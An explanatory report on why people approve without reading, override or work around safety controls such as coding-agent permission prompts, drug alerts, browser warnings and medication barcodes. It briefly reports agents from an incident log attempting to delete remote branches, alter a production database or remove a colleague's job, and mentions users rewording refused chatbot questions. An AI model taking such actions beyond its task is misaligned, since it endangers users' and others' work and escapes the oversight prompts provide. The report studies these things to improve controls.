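# How people abandon or work around AI guardrails and other safety controls that cost them effort

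## What users do when a safety control gets in their way

Some safety measures protect people by interrupting them. Prescribing software warns a doctor about a drug interaction, a browser shows a warning page before a suspicious site, or a chatbot declines a request. Measures like these are friction-imposing controls. Each time one acts, it takes some of the user's time or attention, or blocks an option the user wanted. It protects people only as long as they put up with the interruptions. Controls that limit what a language model may say or do are commonly called guardrails.

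A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Each request is called a permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a developer who asks for a single job, a reorganisation of the login code, and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to another program. If the job took an hour and produced forty prompts, the developer would be interrupted every 90 seconds on average while trying to do something else.

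### Five responses

The designers hope for considered compliance, in which the developer reads each prompt, makes a judgement and sticks to it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. A developer who read that command could see that it would affect more than the local machine, and deny it. Developers who consider each prompt still approve most of them, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless.

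Approval without reading occurs when the developer, who has already pressed the "yes" key thirty times, presses it again for that same command. This approval looks the same as a careful one in a log that records only the answers.

A workaround leaves the control in place but defeats its purpose. Angela Sasse, who studies security at University College London, describes in her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* how office staff use "mouse-jigglers" to keep the pointer moving so that the computer never locks its screen. Developers do something similar with sweeping allow rules, which are standing settings that let a class of actions run without a prompt. Allowing the code formatter to run is routine, but allowing every shell command removes the prompts for the commands that can do the most damage and keeps them for minor matters. Anthropic reports that many users set up blanket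 rules like this for convenience.

The developer can also abandon the control, either by switching it off or by moving to another product. Claude Code's "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag puts the agent in bypass mode, where it doesn't ask for approval. Wang and colleagues contrast Codex, OpenAI's agent, which they describe as running in a container cut off from the network, with Aider, which has no such isolation. A developer who finds Codex obstructive can install Aider instead.

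Behaviour does not always fit neatly into one of the five. A developer who turns off the prompts but runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, has replaced one control with another. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) found many such mixtures in interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. Staff who thought they could not follow the official policy often devised a substitute that was less secure than the policy as written but better than nothing. All 118 knew that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. The interviewees had answered a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did, but the findings still suggest that workarounds do not always come from indifference.

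### Who holds the switch

Permission prompts are a user-side control, which the user can configure or turn off. Most safety controls around agents are of this type. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while working, 16 let users set which folders, services or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let users write policies for it. A hosted chatbot's refusals are a provider-side control, because the model runs on the provider's machines and the user can't turn the refusals off.

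People usually abandon a user-side control by changing a setting. They stay customers, and the provider can count how many have made the change. To get away from a provider-side control, they have to switch to another chatbot or run a freely downloadable model on their own computer. The provider then sees only a drop in traffic and can't tell whether a person left over refusals or over the price. Many will keep their account and take only the refused kind of question elsewhere, which is even harder to detect.

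Making every control provider-side would not solve the problem. Herley (2014), in *More is Not the Answer*, argues that many security measures are optional because the right action is often too unclear to mandate. The designer of a warning cannot know whether a given instance is a true alarm, and so leaves the decision to the user. Permission prompts exist for much the same reason. Where a measure is mandatory, Herley expects overwhelmed users to do the minimum it demands, so users who can no longer turn a control off may still work around it or stop using the product.

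### Measures and their denominators

Published studies measure these responses in different ways. The override rate is the share of alerts or warnings that users proceed past, rightly or wrongly. The equivalent for permission prompts is the approval rate. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that are stopped, either by the control itself or by the person responding to it. Abandonment is measured as the share of sessions with the control off, the share of users who ever switched it off, or the time before they did.

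A hypothetical company shows how much these figures can differ. A hundred developers use a coding agent for a month. Ninety of them run 10 sessions each. The other ten run 60 sessions each and use bypass mode for every session after the tenth. Each session without bypass mode produces 20 approval prompts, of which the ninety approve 92% and the ten approve 99%.

| Measure | Out of | Value at the invented company |
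|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | prompts shown | 18,540 of 20,000, or 92.7% |
| Sessions with the control off | all sessions | 500 of 1,500, or 33% |
| Users who ever switched it off | all users | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Time to abandonment | users, followed over time | 10 sessions for ten users; longer, if ever, for ninety |
| Detection rate | dangerous actions proposed | unknown: the log does not mark which actions were dangerous |

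A tenth of the users switch off the prompts, but they are the heavy users, so a third of sessions run without protection. The approval rate doesn't count those sessions. If those ten users had kept their prompts and gone on approving 99% of them, the company's rate would have been higher, at 94.8%. When they switch off, the least attentive answers drop out of the count, so the rate looks better even though fewer sessions are protected.

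Three published figures can't be usefully compared because they measure different things. Anthropic says that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, which is a share of prompts. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, report from interviews at an energy company that 50% of employees shared passwords. That is a share of people, and it doesn't measure how many logins used a borrowed password. In their follow-up survey of 1,256 employees, 32.6% said they would most likely respond to a file-access problem by emailing the restricted files to the whole work group. All four answers the survey offered broke the policy, so this figure shows how many people preferred one breach over the other three, not how many would break the policy in practice.

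### What a high approval rate can and cannot show

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous. A reviewer who reads every prompt and denies only the dangerous one approves 99.9% of them, while a reviewer who says yes without reading approves 100%. The approval rate therefore differs by only 0.1 percentage points between complete protection and none.

Real users also deny harmless actions, because the agent has misunderstood the job or picked a clumsy method, and these denials far outnumber denials of dangerous actions. If *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous ones that the user denies and *f* the share of harmless ones that the user denies, then the approval rate is 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. With *p* at 0.001 and *f* at 0.07, the approval rate is 92.9% for a user who denies every dangerous action and 93.0% for a user who denies none,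 so Anthropic's 93% is consistent with either. The high override rates of drug alerts in hospitals are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alerts deserved to be heeded.

Comparing users' answers to dangerous and harmless prompts gives better evidence of inattention. An experimenter can plant simulated dangerous actions among the ordinary ones, and a user who denies both at the same rate is not telling them apart. If users deny planted actions less often at the fiftieth prompt than at the fifth, the number of prompts is probably the cause. Response times also help, since a third of a second is too short to read a long command, but a quick approval of a familiar one-word command may be sensible.

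Ordinary logs are a poor replacement for such a test. Anthropic tested an automated classifier on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, taken from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. That was a reasonable use of the cases, but using them to measure the employees' own vigilance would overstate it, because the set could not include a dangerous action that the user approved and nobody noticed.

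### Why refusing can make sense

Even proven inattention leaves open whether the user is making a mistake. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it daily, while the benefit goes to the few who would otherwise have become victims. If a piece of advice lowers the yearly chance of harm by Δ*p*, and the harm costs *H*, then following it is worthwhile only when

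ΔCost < Δ*p* · *H*

Many measures fail this test by a wide margin. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim needs ten hours to clear up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that took more than about one second a day would waste more time than the attack. For phishing (fake sites that collect passwords), Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. At ten hours per victim, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user. A user who inspected web addresses for one minute a day would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing.

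Herley's most extreme example is the certificate warning, which a browser shows when it cannot verify a site's identity. As far as he could determine, practically all such warnings were false alarms. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, and a site without one didn't trigger the warning. He knew of no user whom a warning had saved from harm. On that evidence, users who overrode every warning would almost never have been wrong, at least on the web of 2009, when most pages were unencrypted.

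Permission prompts may pass the same test. If a prompt takes five seconds to read and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, reading prompts for each dangerous action. Reading them is worthwhile if the damage would take longer than that to repair, as it might for a leaked password but would not for a deleted scratch file. If each prompt takes up thirty seconds because it breaks the developer's concentration, the break-even point rises above eight hours. These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how much time each interruption takes up and how often an action is dangerous.

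Herley's test applies to one control at a time. A year earlier, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) had proposed in *The Compliance Budget* that employees have a limited willingness to comply, which organisations should manage like money. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the decision to comply depended on the burdens and benefits that people experienced or expected for themselves, and on those they perceived for the company. In Sasse's later summary, the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and it accumulates from task to task. A developer whose patience has been used up by password changes and login screens may therefore skip a prompt that would be worth reading on its own. Seventeen interviews can make such a limit plausible, but they cannot show where it lies or that behaviour changes suddenly once people reach it.

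Some employees break security rules because they can't follow them, however much effort they are willing to make. In their 2013 study, Kirlappos and colleagues met employees who couldn't comply because, for example, the company's encrypted USB drives were too small for the files.

The main objection to the economic account is that users misjudge the trade-off when the harm is rare. In the same study, for example, employees believed that nobody could recover deleted files from a lost drive and that a Windows password made a laptop's contents safe. They also took comfort from having broken the rules many times without consequence, which is weak evidence of safety. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves 500 without reading them has a 61% chance of having met no dangerous one. Ignorance only partly explains this behaviour, though, since the survey respondents who favoured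 emailing the restricted files also rated that option four out of five for severity. They saw the missed deadline as certain and the security breach as merely possible.

Herley concedes that users may underestimate the benefit of a precaution, but argues that this hardly matters when nobody can force them to take it, because the decision is theirs. This is hard to fault as a prediction of what users will do, but it doesn't show that they choose wisely, especially when their mistakes harm other people. Herley could set that concern aside for phishing. Banks absorbed most of the losses, but even if users had borne them all, they would have lost only about 33 cents per person per year. No comparable total exists for coding agents, and the damage can easily fall on other people. Anthropic's log includes one agent that attempted to change a live production database and another that tried to delete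 a computing job it had picked because of a similar name, although the job could have belonged to a colleague. A developer who skips the prompts may correctly judge how much of their own time this saves, yet overlook the risk to a colleague's work.

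## Alert fatigue and habituation: evidence from hospitals and software warnings

Hospitals have recorded how people respond to safety alerts for much longer than the makers of coding agents have. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for instance that the drug interacts with another one or resembles something on the patient's allergy list. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. The software logs the alert and the doctor's response, so researchers can count millions of overrides.

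The figure researchers quote most often is that doctors override 49–96% of drug alerts. It comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The range covers separate studies of different alerts in different places, and the systems studied are now at least twenty years old. Later figures are similar. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. At the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

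### Two mechanisms with one name

The usual explanation for these rates is alert fatigue, a term that covers two mechanisms. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort, many of them uninformative, and start to miss the ones that matter. The second is habituation, which Ancker and colleagues call desensitization. Clinicians pay the most attention to an alert when it is new and less each time it returns, even if they have plenty of time.

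Overload and habituation call for different remedies. A hospital whose doctors are overloaded should remove useless alerts or simplify the surrounding work. If the doctors are habituated, the hospital could keep the same number of alerts but replace the old ones or change how they look.

Medical papers often blur the distinction between alert fatigue and habituation. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition of alert fatigue that covers only habituation, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) includes high volume, low relevance and poor timing as causes, and treats the raised override rate as part of fatigue itself. Under this second definition,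 a high override rate can't be evidence that fatigue makes doctors override alerts, because fatigue is partly defined by that rate.

### Overload against habituation in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested the two mechanisms against each other using records from January 2010 to June 2013 at the Institute for Family Health, a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The 112 primary-care clinicians in the sample, 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners, received 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 clinical reminders over 430,803 patient visits. A reminder usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record, and recommended something like a flu vaccine or a blood test. Clicking "accept" or opening the suggested set of orders counted as acceptance.

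No standard measure of overload existed, so the researchers built their own. They measured the amount of work by patients and visits per year, and its complexity by alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. They couldn't check by hand which of more than a million alerts were useful, so they counted repeats instead, meaning alerts that the same clinician received for the same patient within the same year. About a quarter of each clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

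Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. After adjusting for other characteristics of the clinicians and their patients, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82), and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). In the raw figures, clinicians above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8%, and those below it accepted 26.7%. Workload made no visible difference, as clinicians with more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders and those with fewer accepted 21.7%.

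If the association is causal, extra reminders can reduce the total amount of recommended care. The number of reminders a clinician accepts per visit would be proportional to *r* × 0.7^*r*, where *r* is the number shown, which peaks at about 2.8. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders acts on 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 9.8%, and the clinician would act on 0.49. Given the confidence interval, the peak could be anywhere from two to five reminders, and a comparison between clinicians cannot establish that the number of reminders caused the difference.

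Drug alerts were a weaker test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall. The effect of repeated alerts was similar in size but could have been due to chance. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors 0.2%, a more than fourfold difference after adjustment. Ancker and colleagues suggest this is because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and follow guidelines more closely.

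To test for habituation, the researchers looked at reminders that the clinics introduced during the study and that ran for at least six months and reached at least ten clinicians five or more times each. Only six qualified, with data from 46 clinicians. If clinicians had become habituated, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with one reminder, for flu vaccines in patients over 65, but the season probably explains the decline, since patients who came in late in the winter had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

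Ancker and colleagues concluded that the data fitted overload and did not support habituation, but their case against habituation is fairly weak. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may have been inclined to dismiss a new one from the day it appeared. Monthly averages would also miss a response that fades within the first few exposures. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats towards overload, yet habituation would produce the same result, because a repeat is the same alert shown to the same person again.

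Repeated overrides may also reflect a decision that the clinician has already made. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeat reminders for the same patient if they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This could be habit, but a doctor who has concluded that a patient can take two drugs together has no reason to reconsider at every renewal.

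One result is also hard to explain by overload. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, by a factor of 1.91 for each additional drug alert. The researchers suspect a hidden difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they took. If a hidden difference can almost double acceptance in one comparison, another could explain part of the 30% fall.

Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite do not settle the matter. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. At a children's hospital that retired irrelevant interaction alerts, the override rate among pharmacists fell from 93% to 86%. This could reflect relief from overload, but the rate could also have fallen simply because the retired alerts were ones pharmacists always overrode. If pharmacists overrode 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital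 removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without paying any more attention than before.

### Changes over time

Habituation develops over time, so studies that follow the same alerts for longer should be more informative. Légat and colleagues describe two long series on drug-allergy alerts. In one, from two large academic medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3% of alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. In the other, the override rate rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006.

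A rise over several years has many possible causes besides habituation. Staff leave, software rules change and allergy lists fill up with errors. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose skin tests for penicillin allergy were negative. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 again had the allergy on their record without good reason. Doctors who saw more false entries each year would override more alerts even if they read every alert.

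Shorter studies reduce some of these problems. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial. Doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. This decline is consistent with habituation, since doctors kept seeing the same kind of alert. But they may also have recruited the most suitable patients first, so that later alerts were more often for patients they had good reason to pass over.

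Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital during the first 18 months of a new record system. Its alerts appeared as a line of text beneath the order and did not stop the doctor from working. Cha and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the relevant part of the order unchanged. Doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise at month 12, and its average was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

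The analysis included only doctors who wrote orders in every month, so staff turnover cannot explain the rise. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which fits both mechanisms, since more alerts mean a heavier load and more repetition. The number of alerts also rose after the first year. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so the doctors could have learned which alerts they could safely ignore.

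### How many overrides were appropriate

To find out whether doctors were right to override an alert, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review the patient's chart and judge the override against agreed criteria. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and it varied greatly by type of alert. The ranges below come from the individual studies.

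| Kind of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Some of these ranges differ from those in the review's summary. For example, the summary gives 95% as the highest share of interaction overrides that were appropriate, but no study in the review's table reports more than 84%. The 95% in the table is an override rate.

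Doctors overrode allergy and interaction alerts at similar rates, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and sometimes very few of the interaction overrides. An override rate of 90% therefore doesn't show how many of the overrides were appropriate.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' standards. In two studies of outpatient practices, both covering 2009 to 2011, reviewers judged 12% and 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate. Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right.

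The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each. Even among these clinicians, 338 of 496 overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers that included sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. Since the sample contained only the heaviest overriders, it can't be used to estimate the error rate for other clinicians.

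Chart review can separate harmless overrides from dangerous ones, but it provides little evidence of how much attention the doctor paid to the alert. A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it may still be right if the patient happens to tolerate the drug. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and a doctor can select either in a second.

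Evidence on whether overrides harm patients is limited. Only five of the 23 studies examined adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these events. For drug-allergy alerts, Légat and colleagues found only one study of outcomes, in which overridden alerts seldom led to harm.

### False alarms in an allergy checker

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, looked for false alarms without using a panel of reviewers. For each of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, they checked whether the patient had received the drug before. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts.

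Most of the alerts look unnecessary. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the others concerned a related one, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is easier to defend because in the remaining 18% of cases the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction that led to the entry.

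Many of the alerts were false alarms, but the doctors may not have weighed each one. They overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug and 98.9% for patients who had received it. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors who weighed each alert would presumably have accepted more of those for life-threatening reactions or for patients with no record of the drug, unless nearly all of these were false alarms too.

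Masud and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, "automatism", in which doctors override alerts by reflex. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. But prescribers there override 81.3% of interrupting alerts overall and accept almost one in five. If they override allergy alerts by reflex, they do not do so equally for all interrupting alerts.

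Suppressing every allergy alert for patients who had received the drug before would spare prescribers more than 70,000 overrides a year, but it would also remove two-thirds of the alerts they accepted (718 of 1,074 in 2023). They would still override 98.8% of the remaining alerts unless seeing fewer alerts changed how they responded. A trial could test for that change, and a reduction in overrides on the remaining alerts would be good evidence of overload.

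### Browser warnings

Web browser warnings allow a cleaner comparison because one kind is nearly always right. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users of Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox responded to 25,405,944 warnings during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share statistics.

Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. Both browsers used the same Google list of dangerous sites, which had so few false alarms that users should almost never have continued. Herley had dismissed certificate warnings as practically all false alarms, and users clicked through them more often, 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

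Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates arose because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on each visit. Suppose a user sees certificate warnings at ten sites, continues to three of them, and returns to one of those three another ten times. Firefox shows ten warnings and records three click-throughs, a rate of 30%. Chrome shows 20 warnings and records 13 click-throughs, a rate of 65%, even though the user made the same decisions.

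The design of the warnings also differed. To get past a certificate warning, a Firefox user had to click three times and a Chrome user once. The extra clicks may not explain Firefox's lower click-through rate, because Chrome also had the higher rate for malware warnings, which took two clicks to bypass in Chrome and only one in Firefox. One possible reason is that Chrome blocked a whole page if it loaded a single component from a listed site, while Firefox silently blocked only the component. Chrome users could therefore see malware warnings on sites they knew and trusted.

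Akhawe and Felt also found signs that some users were thinking. A fifth of those who clicked through Firefox's certificate warning first unticked the default option to remember the exception permanently. Chrome users responded differently to different certificate errors. They ignored the most frequent error most often, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of fatigue. But that error may also be the most often harmless, and the browser's statistics are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

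Earlier laboratory studies had found higher click-through rates. In two of them, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through Firefox certificate warnings similar to the one in the field study. In the second, over 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another laboratory study, 53% of participants clicked through a warning at a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. Field statistics avoid this problem, but they don't show what the user knew about the site.

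Google then showed Chrome users six experimental certificate warnings during their normal browsing, across 130,754 impressions, varying the pictures, the style and the steps needed to continue. A version modelled on Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate, but closed only part of the gap between Chrome and Firefox. Google later redesigned the warning to steer people towards the safe choice, with a prominent button for leaving and a less obvious way to continue. Many more users turned back, although most still did not understand the danger. Whether people heed a warning therefore does not reliably show whether they paid attention to it or understood it.

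### Habituation measured directly

Most studies that attribute ignored warnings to habituation have not measured it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, list eleven earlier studies of security warnings, all of which tested people in a single session. Seven of them inferred habituation from other results. In one of these seven, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those participants blamed their daily exposure to warnings.

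In the theory that Vance and colleagues use, the brain forms a model of a stimulus the first time it appears, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and responds less when they match. Two signs of habituation are that the response weakens with repetition and that it recovers after a rest. Recovery helps to distinguish habituation from judgement, since a person who has concluded that a warning is worthless has no reason to pay more attention to it after a rest.

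The initial decline can be very fast. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. Ancker's monthly averages could not have detected a decline that fast.

Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments. In the first, participants viewed warnings over a five-day working week while the researchers scanned their brains and tracked their eyes. Some warnings always looked the same. Others were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed between exposures. They might gain a symbol or a red background, shake, or grow. Attention declined over the week and only partly recovered overnight. Attention to the polymorphic warnings declined considerably less.

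This experiment measured habituation itself, but participants in the scanner had no app to install and nothing to lose, so the second experiment took place in the field. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their mobile devices and saw either standard or polymorphic warnings about the permissions that the apps requested. Both groups heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower in the polymorphic group, whose adherence was still high at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), an announcement by the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, Brigham Young, puts the benefit of changing the warnings' appearance at "20 percent more of the time", which could mean 20 percentage points or a relative increase of a fifth.

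Comparing the two groups is the best way so far to separate habituation from overload and from sensible judgement, because changing how a warning looks does not reduce the number of warnings or make them more accurate. If people had stopped responding only because warnings were too frequent or usually wrong, a new background colour should have made little difference.

However, Vance and colleagues chose the four variations that had held attention best in earlier tests, and a red or shaking warning may also suggest greater danger. That could explain why people heeded the polymorphic warnings more from the start, but it explains the slower decline less well. Three weeks is also short compared with years of daily use, and people may eventually get used to the variety too.

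### Interpreting a high override rate

A high override rate may result from fatigue, poor alerts, good judgement or a combination of these. As with permission prompts, the rate alone is not enough to show which, so it is more useful to ask whether people respond differently when the danger is greater.

Doctors in one emergency department overrode fewer alerts for sicker patients. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied 102,887 alerts at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where doctors used the same type of non-interrupting alert that Cha and colleagues examined. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least severely ill, and the rate rose steadily in between. The pattern remained after adjustment for the doctor's seniority and specialty, the patient's complaint, and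 the type of alert and drug. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than trainees, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that experience mainly teaches doctors to click past alerts.

This is some evidence of judgement, although how ill a patient is does not measure how dangerous an order is. The same department overrode 51.9% of its allergy alerts, about half the rate in Birmingham. This shows that a 99% override rate is not inevitable for allergy alerts, but it does not prove that the gentler design worked better, because differences in the patients, the alert rules or the way the alerts appeared could all have contributed.

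People can also learn to respond about as often as alerts deserve action without recognising which ones do. Ancker and colleagues mention this tendency, called probability matching. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts deserve action. A doctor who can tell them apart accepts those 50, while one who only senses that about one alert in twenty is worthwhile may accept 50 at random, of which two or three will deserve action. Both doctors override 95% of alerts, but the second misses 47 or 48 of the 50 that matter.

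Researchers in computer security have proposed a measure that would tell these doctors apart. Companies employ analysts to screen alerts about possible attacks, and Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define one sign of fatigue in these analysts as a loss of accuracy over a shift:

Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

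Here *Q*(*t*) is the share of alerts that the analyst classifies correctly after working for time *t*. A positive value means that the analyst has become less accurate. Missed dangers may not show up in overall accuracy, just as they may not show up in an approval rate, so accuracy on real attacks needs to be measured separately.

That count is difficult because real attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, an analyst who screened 200 alerts per shift would see a real attack about once in 50 shifts. Finding out from ordinary work whether that analyst misses more attacks in the last hour than in the first would take years, but planted test alerts could provide enough cases within weeks.

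## Workarounds: the control stays on but no longer protects

When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the hospital's software records it. Workarounds are harder to count because people do the job in a way that keeps the control from triggering, or keeps anyone from noticing when it does.

### What counts as a workaround

A workaround leaves a control in place but defeats its purpose. It is deliberate, as when a nurse scans a spare copy of a patient's barcode to save a trip to the bedside, whereas scanning the wrong patient's wristband by mistake is an error. Saboteurs also act deliberately, but they want to cause harm, while people who work around a control usually want to finish their work. Overriding a warning is different because the designers provided a way to do it, such as a button or a menu of reasons. A legitimate adaptation departs from the usual procedure but keeps the protection,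 for example when a hospital has a second nurse check each drug while the scanners are down.

By this definition, a chatbot user who rewords a refused question until the model answers is working around the refusal, unless the new wording clears up a misunderstanding.

Some cases are hard to classify because they depend on a motive that an observer can't see. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counted a failure to check a patient's identity band as a workaround if the time needed for the check seemed to be the obstacle. A nurse who forgot would look the same to an observer. In other cases, nobody could have followed the rule. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that workers sometimes can't do maintenance without bypassing a machine's guard.

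Hospital researchers often use a looser definition. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a study at several hospitals, quotes one that covers "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". This definition would include harmless improvisation, but the word "temporary" would exclude a machine guard that stays bypassed for years.

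### Barcodes away from the bedside

Many hospitals use barcodes to catch a wrong drug before a patient receives it. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses giving drugs, interviewed 29 of them along with pharmacists and managers, and attended staff meetings. They also took part in one hospital's review of how its system could fail, and analysed a month of override logs from the other four.

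They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. In seven of the types, staff skipped a step, such as comparing the drug's label with the patient's record. In one, they did steps out of order, recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed or added a step, for instance by carrying several patients' drugs at once or muting the alarms to avoid disturbing people. Koppel and colleagues counted any departure from the rules or the designers' intentions as a workaround, so a few of their types, such as giving a drug without scanning the wristband, can appear in the logs as overrides.

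One type of workaround left the system running normally but removed its most important check. Under the official procedure, the nurse fetches the drug, compares its label with the electronic record, scans the drug's barcode and then scans the patient's wristband. The software compares both scans with the doctor's orders and raises an alert if they don't match. The nurse then gives the drug and records it.

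Some staff made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and kept them on door frames, carts, clipboards or their own belts. When a nurse scans a copy, the software finds a matching order and raises no alert. It still checks the drug, dose and time, but it no longer checks that the person in the bed is the patient named on the order. If the nurse then goes into the wrong room and gives the drug to another patient, the record will still show that the right patient received it.

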